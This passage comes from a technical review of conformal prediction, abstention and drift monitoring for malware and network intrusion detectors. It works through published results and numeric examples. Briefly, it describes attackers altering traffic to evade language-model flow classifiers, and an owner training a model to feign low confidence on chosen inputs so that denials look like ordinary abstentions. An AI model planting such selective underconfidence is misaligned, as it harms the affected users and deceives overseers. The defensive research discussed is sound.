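or 19 attacks for an error level of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 99 attacks by random labelling would take about 990,000 checks. A developer who wants a guarantee for each of nine attack families needs that many examples of every family.

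Even with 99 attacks, the threshold is unreliable because the single most unusual attack determines it. The intended 1% error rate is guaranteed only on average, over all the reference sets the developer might have drawn. About one in 20 sets of 99 attacks would produce a threshold that excludes the correct label for more than 3% of future attacks.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often wrong labels appear alongside the right one. A detector that separates attacks from benign traffic poorly can achieve 99% coverage for both classes by giving most events both labels.

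### Judging another model's verdict

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, instead lets a malware classifier make its prediction as usual, then uses p-values to decide whether to accept the prediction or withhold it for closer inspection. Barbero and colleagues call this conformal evaluation and named their revised version Transcendent.

Conformal evaluation produces two numbers, credibility and confidence. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class. Confidence here means one minus the highest p-value of any other class.

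| p-value for malware | p-value for benign | Prediction | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.43 | benign | 0.43 | 0.905 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | benign | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | malware | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The file in the last row fits neither class. Its confidence is high only because it fits "benign" even worse than "malware", which is why Transcend relies mainly on credibility.

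About 5% of ordinary malware has a p-value of 0.05 or less for its own class, so Barbero and colleagues go too far when they interpret low credibility as a high probability that the file has drifted away from the training data. A threshold on credibility can still be useful if misclassified files tend to fall below it. Using reference data, Transcendent chooses a pair of thresholds, one for each class, that gives the highest F1 on accepted predictions while withholding less than 15% of predictions. Trying 10,000 random pairs worked about as well as trying all 1.3 million pairs on a grid. These thresholds carry no guarantee, because they are the ones that worked best on past data.

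The original Transcend was also impractical. To score a training example fairly, it left that example out, retrained the classifier on all the others, and repeated this for every example. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 CPU-years for their Android experiment, in which training the classifier once took about ten minutes. They proposed two cheaper versions:

- The inductive version divides the training data once, using one part to train the classifier and the other as the reference set. It took 11.5 CPU-hours, but the result depends on which examples happen to land in the reference set.
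- The cross-conformal version divides the data into ten parts. Each part serves as the reference set for a classifier trained on the other nine, and the system accepts a prediction if a majority of the ten comparisons support it. This took about 36 CPU-hours, which ten processors could share.

The same idea can be applied to more than two classes. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) calculates a p-value for each known source of jailbreak prompts to measure how typical a new prompt is of that source.

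### Five years of Android apps

The 2017 evaluation of Transcend simulated drift by training on one collection of apps and testing on another. Barbero and colleagues found that the training and test malware differed more than three times as much as in apps that had changed naturally, so the drift was unusually easy to detect.

They therefore took 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from a single repository, dated from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on each of the following 48 months. The classifier, Drebin, draws a straight boundary between malicious and benign apps based on features such as permissions and web addresses. The table gives its F1 over the whole test period. "Approximate original" is a shortcut that leaves out a tenth of the training data at a time instead of a single app.

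| Predictions counted | Approximate original | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Accepted by credibility | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Accepted by the classifier's own probability | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

When it withheld no predictions, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With the approximate original and the inductive version, F1 on accepted predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years. Adding a threshold on confidence raised the inductive version from 0.76 to 0.89 and made little difference to the others. The share of withheld apps began near 15% and rose over the years, and an operator could also use this rise as a signal to retrain.

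For two of the three versions, F1 on the withheld predictions was zero, which means the classifier would have missed all of the withheld malware. That is a strong result, but Barbero and colleagues go further and conclude that every withheld prediction would have been wrong. F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign, so the classifier may have been right about some of the withheld benign apps.

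Why credibility did so much better than the classifier's probability is less clear. The nonconformity score in this experiment was closeness to the decision boundary, and p-values depend only on the order of the scores. If the probability also rises steadily with distance from the boundary, suitable thresholds on either number would withhold the same apps. In that case, the advantage probably comes from where the search placed the thresholds rather than from extra information in the p-values.

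That nonconformity score can also miss unfamiliar apps. An app far on the benign side of the boundary gets high credibility as a benign app, even if nothing like it appeared in training. Measuring distance from known examples, as CADE does, could flag such an app.

Barbero and colleagues also tested an earlier method, by Linusson and colleagues, that uses conformal prediction itself to decide which predictions to withhold. On the Android apps, the predictions it accepted were about as bad as the ones it withheld. It did much better on a collection of PDF files from a five-week period in which little had changed. This fits the theory, since a method that relies on exchangeability should perform worst when the data drift.

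### Newer and packed Windows programs

Yumlembam and colleagues asked whether disagreement within an ensemble works better than a probability as a nonconformity score. They trained their detector, the combination of LightGBM and ten neural networks described earlier, on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018. They tested it on other EMBER files, on BODMAS files from 2019 and 2020, and on a collection of packed programs. They used validation data to choose each threshold, balancing the acceptance of correct predictions against the withholding of wrong ones.

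The table gives the share of the detector's errors that each method accepted, so lower is better.

| Method | EMBER | BODMAS | Packed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the calibrated probability | 6.4% | 4.1% | 52.0% |
| Conformal evaluation with the probability | 7.1% | 1.6% | 22.8% |
| Conformal evaluation with ensemble uncertainty | 17.6% | 2.7% | 16% |

The paper's main result, the fall from 22.8% to 16%, applies only to the packed programs. The probability did better than the ensemble's uncertainty on the other two collections. An operator would have good reason to choose the ensemble's uncertainty only if they knew in advance that a severe shift was coming.

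Of the detector's 87,881 wrong predictions on packed programs, 85,881 were false positives, meaning benign files that it called malware. These made up about 84% of all the benign files in that collection. The detector had apparently learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Conformal evaluation with ensemble uncertainty would have reduced the accepted errors from about 20,000 to about 14,000, and almost all of the errors avoided would have been false positives.

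Withholding more errors also meant withholding more correct predictions. In a version of the detector with one neural network instead of ten, moving from the simple threshold to conformal evaluation cut the share of errors accepted from 56% to 23%, but it cut the share of correct predictions accepted from 77% to 50%. It did not reduce the number of missed malware files accepted, which was 31 out of 2,345 with the simple threshold and 38 with conformal evaluation.

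### Reweighting the reference set

Other researchers have tried to restore the guarantee after a shift. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant for cases where the mix of inputs has changed but the relationship between features and labels has not. It gives each reference example a weight:

w(x) = how common inputs like x are now / how common they were in the reference data

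Suppose that 4 of the 20 reference malware files are packed, whereas 60% of new malware is packed. Packed files have tripled from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 3. Unpacked files have halved from 80% to 40%, so each gets 0.5. Suppose also that the new file is packed, and so is the one reference file that is at least as unusual. The p-value becomes

p = (3 + 3) / (4 × 3 + 16 × 0.5 + 3) = 6/23 = 0.26

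Without the weights it was 0.095. The new file looked unusual mainly because it was packed, and packing has become normal.

In practice, the operator doesn't know these percentages. The usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the old and new samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability h of being new, the estimated weight is h/(1 − h). This works badly when the two samples are easy to tell apart, because most old examples then get weights near zero and the few that look new dominate the p-value. Weighting cannot help if no old example resembles the new inputs at all.

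The weights also cannot correct a change in what the features mean. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that no method can find the right threshold for every class from unlabelled data alone when inputs and labels may change together in any way.

### Attackers who alter their traffic

Li tested reweighting against attackers who change features under their control, such as the number of packets they send. The detectors were mostly language models trained to classify network flows from written descriptions. Li set an error level of 5% and used 300 flows for calibration and 300 for testing, repeating each experiment with three different samples. The table shows label-set coverage for one model, LLaMA3-8B, after random changes to the test traffic.

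| Dataset | Calibrated on unaltered traffic | Reweighted | Calibrated on altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Reweighting left coverage below 95% on all three datasets and made no difference on CIC-IDS-2018. On RT-IoT2022 it was also erratic, with coverage of 16%, 73% and 64% in the three samples when the changes to the traffic were larger. Li attributes this to the altered flows being too easy to distinguish from the originals, which gave a handful of reference flows nearly all the weight. Reweighting has also failed for safety classifiers, as a later section describes.

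Altering the reference flows in the same way as the test flows brought coverage back to about 95%. The label sets still averaged little more than one label on HIKARI-2021, but on CIC-IDS-2018 they averaged 4.2 of the five possible labels, which would tell an analyst almost nothing. The detector no longer ranked the true label near the top, and changing the threshold does not change the ranking.

In the first of four main theorems about such attacks, Li proves that calibrating on altered traffic gives the full guarantee if the attacker's changes are random and come from the same process that the developer used. But an attacker has no reason to choose changes this way. When Li simulated an attacker who tried 20 changes per flow and kept the one that most reduced the model's probability for the true label, coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for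 another model, Qwen3-8B.

The next theorem allows for a mismatch of this kind:

label-set coverage ≥ 1 − ε − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of nonconformity scores in calibration and under attack, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of scores. The bound is correct, but an operator can't calculate δ for an attacker who has not yet appeared. Measuring the loss of coverage after an attack gives only a minimum for δ. A related theorem shows that the strongest possible attacker reduces coverage by exactly the share of events whose true label the attacker can push out of the label set.

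The remaining theorem gives a condition that removes the loss altogether. If the nonconformity score uses only features that the attacker cannot affect, directly or indirectly, then no attack can change the label set, because the score receives the same input before and after the attack. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

To find such features in RT-IoT2022, Li repeatedly altered the attacker's features at random and discarded any other feature that changed as a result, which left five. A detector using only those five gave the same output in all 180 attack attempts, while the label-set coverage of detectors with the full set of features fell below 1%. But using only five features lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%.

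The theorem is exact, but whether it applies depends on the list of features. Li acknowledges that random trials can miss a dependency. Also, one of the five features is the flow's duration, which a real attacker could presumably change by sending packets more slowly.

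## Declining to decide and passing the case to an analyst

Transcendent withholds the predictions that look least typical of their class and leaves them for closer inspection. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the inspection is less of a burden than the mistakes it prevents.

### When abstaining costs less than deciding

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a correct decision costs nothing, a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, choosing it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so deciding costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining costs c whatever the true label is, so it is the cheaper choice when

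1 − p > c, that is, when p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the detector should flag events whose attack probability is above 0.8, allow those below 0.2 and abstain on the rest. If c is 0.5 or more, a detector with two labels should never abstain, because one label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

In security, missing an attack and blocking a benign file rarely cost the same, which gives two separate thresholds. Suppose a review costs $10, a miss costs $10,000, and automatically blocking a benign file costs $500 in disrupted work. Passing a file with attack probability p costs p × $10,000 on average, which is less than a review if p is below 0.001. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × $500 on average, which is less than a review if p is above 0.98. Files between these thresholds should go to an analyst. If a flag only sent the file to an analyst, flagging and abstaining would be the same.

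The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers impossible in practice. It also works best on ambiguous events, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes from events in regions with little or no training data. The rule sends an unfamiliar attack to an analyst only if the detector's confidence drops, and earlier experiments showed that confidence often doesn't drop.

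Analysts make mistakes too, and treating each review as a fixed penalty can obscure this. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks. When the analyst can review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm probability falls from 0.126 to 0.007. But the probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the analyst dismisses some attacks that the system had correctly flagged.

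### The risk-coverage curve

Many teams can't choose c freely because they have a fixed number of analysts. They need to know how many errors remain if the detector withholds its least confident predictions. Coverage is the share of events the detector decides, and selective risk is the error rate on those events. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The table ranks ten made-up predictions by confidence. Each row shows the result of accepting the predictions down to that point, and the last column shows the risk if all three errors had been ranked last.

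| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Risk with ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
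| 0.60 | right | 90% | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is approximately the average of the selective risks, here 0.153. The ideal ranking gives 0.065, and a random ranking would average 0.30, the overall error rate. An analyst who reviewed the three least confident predictions would catch two of the three errors. The third error has a confidence of 0.95, so the analyst would have to review seven predictions to reach it.

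Only the order of the confidences affects these results. If the detector subtracted 0.4 from every confidence, its calibration would change but the curve would not. Calibration matters for Chow's rule because it compares a probability with a cost. A team that reviews a fixed number of cases needs a good ranking.

### Why the ranking falls short of the ideal

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot examine the gap between a classifier's accuracy and that of an ideal ranking at the same coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier decides itself. If the classifier is right about a share *a* of all cases, the ideal accuracy is 1 up to coverage *a* and *a* / coverage beyond it. For example, if *a* is 0.7 and the classifier's accuracy at 40% coverage is 0.75, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the gap is 0.25.

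They trace the gap to five sources:

- Bayes noise is ambiguity that no detector could resolve from the available features.
- Approximation error is the accuracy lost because the detector makes worse decisions than the best possible detector with the same features.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average probability of a correct verdict in the best selection, minus the same average in the actual selection.
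- Statistical noise comes from using a limited number of test cases, n, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The remaining losses come mainly from imperfect training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot state that the gap is at most the sum of these five terms, but their formula for approximation error needs correcting because it compares the probability that a verdict is right with the probability that the event is an attack. Suppose every event has a 40% chance of being an attack and the detector flags them all. At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. Their formulas give a Bayes noise of 0.4 and no approximation or ranking error, which is 0.2 short of the gap. The best detector would label every event benign and be right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for this one, so the approximation error should be 0.2.

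Their result about recalibration does not depend on that formula. Suppose a detector accepts its most confident 80% of cases, and recalibration then replaces each confidence s with φ(s), where φ is an increasing function. This keeps the cases in the same order, so the detector still accepts the same 80%. The same is true at every other coverage, so the detector's accuracy at each coverage and the gap do not change.

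The proof covers functions applied to the confidence in a verdict. Some corrections instead change the attack probability, which can alter how cases rank by confidence. For example, two events might have attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 on balanced data, so the detector is more confident about the first. If only a tenth of real events are attacks, the base-rate correction changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.05, and the detector becomes less confident about the first event than the second. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases slightly when there are three or more labels.

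In experiments on images, an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap the most. The gap grew as the test images became less like the training images.

### AURORA's month-by-month test

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2026) tests whether malware detectors rank their errors well as apps change. Its evaluation framework, AURORA, uses three collections of Android apps: APIGraph (2012 to 2018), AndroZoo (2019 to 2021) and Transcendent (2014 to 2018), which Barbero and colleagues used to test the method of the same name.

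Herzog and colleagues give the ratio of malware to benign apps as 9:1, but this is reversed. Chen, Ding and Wagner, who assembled this version of APIGraph, state in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) that 90% of its apps are benign. *Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (2025) reports the same for AndroZoo, and Barbero and colleagues' own counts show the same for Transcendent.

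The researchers trained each detector on the first year of apps and then went through the rest month by month, using the first six test months only to choose settings. Each month they did the following:

1. They set a threshold using the detector's scores from earlier months, without labels, so that it would withhold a fixed quota of apps.
2. They kept that threshold for the whole month and measured F1 on the apps the detector accepted.
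3. They added the month's scores to the pool used for the next threshold.

Each month, the detectors also learned from labels for the 50, 100, 200 or 400 most uncertain apps, so the test is easier than a deployment without new labels.

The table compares three detectors on Transcendent, with a quota of 50 apps a month. Drebin is the classifier from Barbero and colleagues' experiment, and DeepDrebin is a simple neural network that uses the same kind of features. The CADE column uses the class probability from a neural classifier trained on CADE's learned representation.

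| | Drebin | CADE | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 without abstention | 71% | 69% | 83% |
| Malware missed without abstention | 39% | 40% | 19% |
| AURC | 1.7% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Months in which abstention raised F1 | 89% | 1% | 100% |
| Average apps withheld per month | 36 | 564 | 62 |
| Standard deviation of apps withheld | 25 | 572 | 37 |

Drebin and CADE perform almost equally well when neither abstains. With 10% malware, their results imply that each misclassified roughly 5% of all apps. Ranking the apps at random would therefore give an AURC of about 5%. CADE's AURC was higher, so withholding apps at random would probably have worked better. CADE also exceeded its quota for withheld apps by 514 a month. When the quota was 400, it exceeded it by 3,375, although the collection averages only about 4,300 apps a month.

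Some of this overshoot may occur because the thresholds depend on scores from earlier versions of the detector, and retraining can change their scale. The results also vary by collection. On APIGraph, abstention helped DeepDrebin in every month under most settings, and it usually helped CADE's class probability too.

Withholding a decision on an app cannot create a new mistake among the apps the detector still decides. F1 falls when the detector withholds a larger share of its correct malware detections than of its errors. Herzog and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that abstention harmed detection in 99% of months for CADE. CADE used analysts' time badly, but it did not let more malware through.

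### Errors near the centre of a cluster

CADE's distance score relies on errors lying far from the centres of known classes, but malware that resembles ordinary benign software lands near the benign centre and gets a low score. Herzog and colleagues found that misclassified apps often lay near cluster centres, so declining to classify the most distant apps still left many errors.

The distance score also failed to fill its quota. With a quota of 50, it withheld no apps on AndroZoo or APIGraph. Its failure to improve F1 on those collections shows only that the threshold never took effect.

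### When abstention removes mostly malware

A detector can lower its error rate by withholding its decisions on most of the malware. Suppose a month has 900 benign apps and 100 malicious ones. The detector catches 70 of the malicious apps, misses 30 and wrongly flags 20 benign ones. It then withholds its decisions on 150 of the apps.

| | Before | Withheld | Still decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 70 | 65 | 5 |
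| Malware missed | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Benign apps flagged | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Benign apps passed | 880 | 50 | 830 |

The error rate falls from 5% to 1.8%, but F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.40, because the detector misses two thirds of the malware it still decides on. AURORA therefore also calculates an AURC in which the risk is 1 − F1. On AndroZoo with 200 labels a month, HCC, a detector that also learns from malware families, had an ordinary AURC of 1.0%, close to DeepDrebin's 0.8%. But HCC's F1-based AURC was 55.1%, compared with 6.9% for a DeepDrebin initially trained on only 4,800 apps.

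Herzog and colleagues treat such one-sided abstention as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what analysts do with the withheld apps. In the example, they would receive 85 of the 100 malicious apps. If they judged all of them correctly, the detector and analysts together would miss 10 instead of 30. If nobody looked at the withheld apps, the detector's low error rate would be misleading. An F1 calculated only on accepted apps would be the same in both cases.

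### Learning when to abstain

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns when to abstain through reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards and penalties. For each app, the detector can answer "benign", answer "malware" or abstain. The rewards for correct answers and the penalties for mistakes are larger for malware and for later apps.

Leaving those weights aside, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Abstaining loses 10 points if the verdict the model would otherwise have given was right, and earns 0.1 if it was wrong. Some versions add a further penalty for abstaining.

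These rewards never make abstaining the best choice, because the opposite verdict would lose only 1 point in the first case and earn 1 in the second. A model that learned the rewards perfectly would therefore never abstain, but this one abstained on up to several hundred apps a month. Either the code differs from the published formula or the abstentions result from imperfect learning.

The experiments used Transcendent and Hypercube, a collection of apps from 2021 to 2023, each with two sets of features. The table gives the average F1 over the test period, with the number of apps withheld per month in brackets. The quota version withholds the most uncertain apps and has no learned abstain action. None of these versions learned from new labels during the test.

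| Collection and features | No abstention | Monthly quota | Learned abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 60.8 | 62.9 (50) | 67.4 (53) |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 44.4 | 51.5 (400) | 53.8 (630) |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 58.0 | 61.3 (200) | 61.1 (242) |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 49.7 | 55.0 (400) | 55.4 (592) |

Learned abstention was clearly better than a similar quota only in the first row. In the others, it withheld more apps for about the same F1 or a modest gain. Each figure comes from a single run. McFadden and colleagues emphasise a larger advantage, an average of 18.7 points over the best conventional detector when both withhold the same number of apps, but this includes the effect of using a different classifier as well as the effect of abstention.

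Retraining a detector only on the apps it withholds can also make it worse. On Transcendent with Drebin features and the highest penalty for abstaining, the model withheld fewer than three apps a month, so it got very few new labels. Its average F1 was 53.7, lower than that of the version that never abstained or retrained.

### How many cases analysts can review

McFadden and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. The detector in the running example screens a million events a day and already raises about 1,090 alerts. If it also abstained on 0.1% of events, it would send analysts another 1,000 cases a day. Even if analysts ignored the alerts and reviewed only these cases, the backlog would grow by 920 a day and reach 27,600 after 30 days, which is nearly a year's work at 80 a day.

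If the detector could pass only 80 of a million events to analysts, it would decide the rest itself, for a coverage of 99.992%. An attack it would otherwise miss would reach an analyst only if it ranked among the 80 most uncertain events. An attack closely disguised as normal traffic probably wouldn't rank that high.

Analysts' capacity also depends on how thorough each review must be. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) says that large security teams expect to assess an incident, which may combine several alerts, within five to ten minutes. Herzog and colleagues cite a range of four hours to six weeks for analysing a malware sample by hand.

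Sending a case to the queue doesn't guarantee that an analyst will review it. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which large organisations received up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. Their own system, used in Microsoft Defender, ranks incidents by urgency. It gives more weight to rare signs of attack, but until it is retrained, it ignores signs that weren't in its training data. This stops meaningless new data from pushing an incident up the queue. But when a detector sends an analyst an event because it is unfamiliar, the unfamiliar features don't raise the event's priority.

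Two ranking methods can both use analysts' time well and still choose different cases. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, grouped 74,909 alerts into 503 clusters with identical features and had each method choose 32 clusters. Benign alerts made up 4.1% of an isolation forest's choices and 0.7% of an autoencoder's, both well below the 10% limit, but they chose none of the same clusters. Half of the alerts were real threats, so staying below the limit was much easier than it would be in the running example, where only 8% are.

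A second automated system can review cases before they reach an analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system based on a language model on 1,247 alerts. The system missed 3.1% of the attacks and passed on 18.4% of the alerts for further investigation. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert. Most of the alerts it passed on were real attacks, and the figures imply that it passed on about 1.2% of the benign ones. At that rate, if a detector declined to decide 1,000 events that were nearly all benign, the system would pass about 12 to analysts and cost $109. However, almost all the attacks in the test were two kinds of web scanning, and the system missed all three service scanning alerts.

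### While the case waits

When a detector abstains, the operator must also decide how to handle the event until someone reviews it. Security products often quarantine suspicious files, which protects users but keeps them from opening the benign ones. If the operator releases the file, abstaining has the same immediate effect as a benign verdict, and if the file is malicious, a later review can only limit the damage. Holding a network connection or a chatbot reply for hours is rarely practical, so those systems need a fast second check or a default action.

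The cost of abstaining therefore depends on the queue. In the earlier example, a review cost $10 and an automatic block cost $500. If a quarantined file waits so long that the delay costs $500, reviewing it costs more than blocking it automatically. Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as a fixed c, but in practice c rises with every case waiting for an analyst.

Quarantine also lets whoever controls the detector deny service while appearing cautious. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a model's owner can train it to report low confidence for chosen groups or kinds of input while staying accurate elsewhere. A security vendor could use the same technique to delay a competitor's software, and each delay would look like an ordinary abstention.

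## Detecting that the data stream has changed

Abstention handles one event at a time, but a shift in the data usually affects many events. A monitor is a program that compares large groups of events, so it can sometimes detect a change even when no single event looks suspicious. It needs no labels, so an operator can run it from the first day.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor compares a current window of recent events with a reference window of events from a period when the detector worked well. It computes a statistic that measures how much the two windows differ, and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold so that the statistic rarely exceeds it when the data have not changed.

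Larger windows reveal smaller changes but take longer to fill. The choice of reference window also affects which changes a monitor detects. Suppose the distribution of scores moves by 0.01 a week and the alarm threshold is 0.023. A monitor that compares each week with the week before will probably raise no alarm, even though the distribution has moved by 0.2 after 20 weeks. A monitor with a fixed reference window would raise an alarm by about the third week, but it would then keep raising alarms until somebody replaced the reference window, even if the change were harmless.

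### Comparing scores and comparing representations

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the detector's scores in the two windows:

D = the largest value of |F_ref(s) − F_cur(s)| over all scores s

Here F(s) is the share of a window's events that score s or less. If 90% of reference events and 84% of current events score 0.2 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score, D is 0.06. For two windows of n events each, the threshold at the 1% level, which D would exceed in 1% of tests on unchanged data, is about 1.63 × √(2/n). With 10,000 events per window, the threshold is 0.023.

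This test misses any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. New malware that scores like ordinary benign software hardly alters that distribution. Changes in scores can also cancel out, for example if one group of benign files starts to score higher while an equally large group falls to the first group's old scores.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of features or learned representations. It starts from a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical events and near 0 for very different ones:

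k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 × average k between the windows

If the average similarity between events is 0.5 within each window and 0.3 across the two windows, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. To judge whether this is large, a permutation test pools the events from both windows, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the real one.

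MMD can detect changes that don't affect the scores, including changes that have no effect on the detector's accuracy. It misses changes in anything the representation leaves out, and it responds weakly to differences that are small compared with σ. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) sets σ to the median distance between events, as is common. The calculation is also slow for large windows, since two windows of 10,000 events contain about 200 million pairs.

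### The cost of testing every hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so an hourly test at the 1% level will produce about 88 false alarms a year if the data stream never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is 82%. Real traffic will probably cause more false alarms because the threshold formula assumes independent events. Traffic at 3 a.m. differs from traffic at noon, and flows from the same user resemble each other.

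An operator could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 1% by running each test at a significance level of about one in a million. That would raise the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold from 0.023 to 0.038, so the monitor would miss more real changes. The guarantee also covers only one year.

### Betting that something has changed

A betting process allows the monitor to check after every event without accumulating false alarms in this way. It works as follows:

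1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It calculates a conformal p-value for each new event by comparing it with all earlier events, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing each p-value, it places a bet. For example, its wealth doubles if the p-value is 0.1 or less and shrinks to 8/9 of its size otherwise.
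4. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 if α is 1%.

The bet is fair when nothing has changed, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if nothing has changed

If the bets are fair, a monitor that starts with a wealth of 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long it runs. Suppose it stops betting as soon as it reaches 100. If the chance of that were above 1%, its expected wealth would exceed 100 × 1% = 1, but fair bets keep expected wealth at 1.

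If a change makes 30% of p-values fall to 0.1 or below, wealth typically grows by about 13% per event and reaches 100 after about 37 events. If the share rises only to 12%, wealth shrinks because the bet is too large for such a small change. To allow for this, a monitor can divide its wealth among bets of different sizes.

A more serious problem is that wealth typically shrinks by almost 4% per event while nothing changes. After a day without a change, it would be so close to zero that the monitor could not react to anything. One remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but false alarms are then at least 1/α events apart on average. In the example of a million events a day, a threshold of 365 million would allow about one false alarm a year. The change to 30% would still trigger an alarm after about 160 events, because the delay grows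 only with the logarithm of the threshold.

The guarantee covers false alarms only when nothing in the stream changes. A daily cycle in the traffic is a change, so the monitor may raise an alarm about it.

### How a rare attack disappears in ordinary traffic

Suppose a new attack makes up 0.01% of traffic and everything else stays the same. If G(s) is the share of the new attacks that score s or less, then

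F_new(s) = 0.9999 × F_old(s) + 0.0001 × G(s)

|F_new(s) − F_old(s)| = 0.0001 × |G(s) − F_old(s)| ≤ 0.0001

The attack can therefore move the score distribution by at most 0.0001, whatever scores it receives. With windows of 10,000 events, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.023 to signal a change, 230 times as large. Lowering that threshold to 0.0001 would require about 530 million events per window. At a million events a day, filling one window would take 530 days, and ordinary traffic would almost certainly change by more than 0.0001 in that time.

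MMD has the same weakness. With the kernel above, the attack can raise MMD by at most about 0.00014. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) likewise note in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* that monitors of feature distributions do not effectively track changes in a small class.

A monitor can partly overcome dilution by focusing on p-values that ordinary events rarely produce. If every new attack had a conformal p-value of 0.0001 or less, the share of such p-values would double from 0.01% to 0.02%. A betting process focused on that range would typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 120,000 events, or three hours. This works only if the attack looks very unusual, because an attack that resembles normal traffic has similar p-values, and no choice of range will reveal it.

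Watching only the alerts also concentrates the evidence. In the earlier example of silent failure, daily alerts fell from about 1,090 to 1,045 when half of the attacks the detector had been flagging began to evade it. Chance would make the daily count vary by about 33, so a one-day drop of this size would be weak evidence of a change. A drop that lasted ten days would stand out, though its cause might still be unclear.

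### Watching the uncertain region

Sethi and Kantardzic designed Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) to ignore harmless changes. It tracks the share of events that fall close to the classifier's decision boundary. One version uses 20 decision trees, each trained on a random half of the features, and counts an event if its attack probability, averaged across the trees, is between 0.25 and 0.75. When the share moves more than two standard deviations from its usual value in either direction, MD3 collects labels for the next few hundred or few thousand events. It retrains the classifier only if accuracy has fallen.

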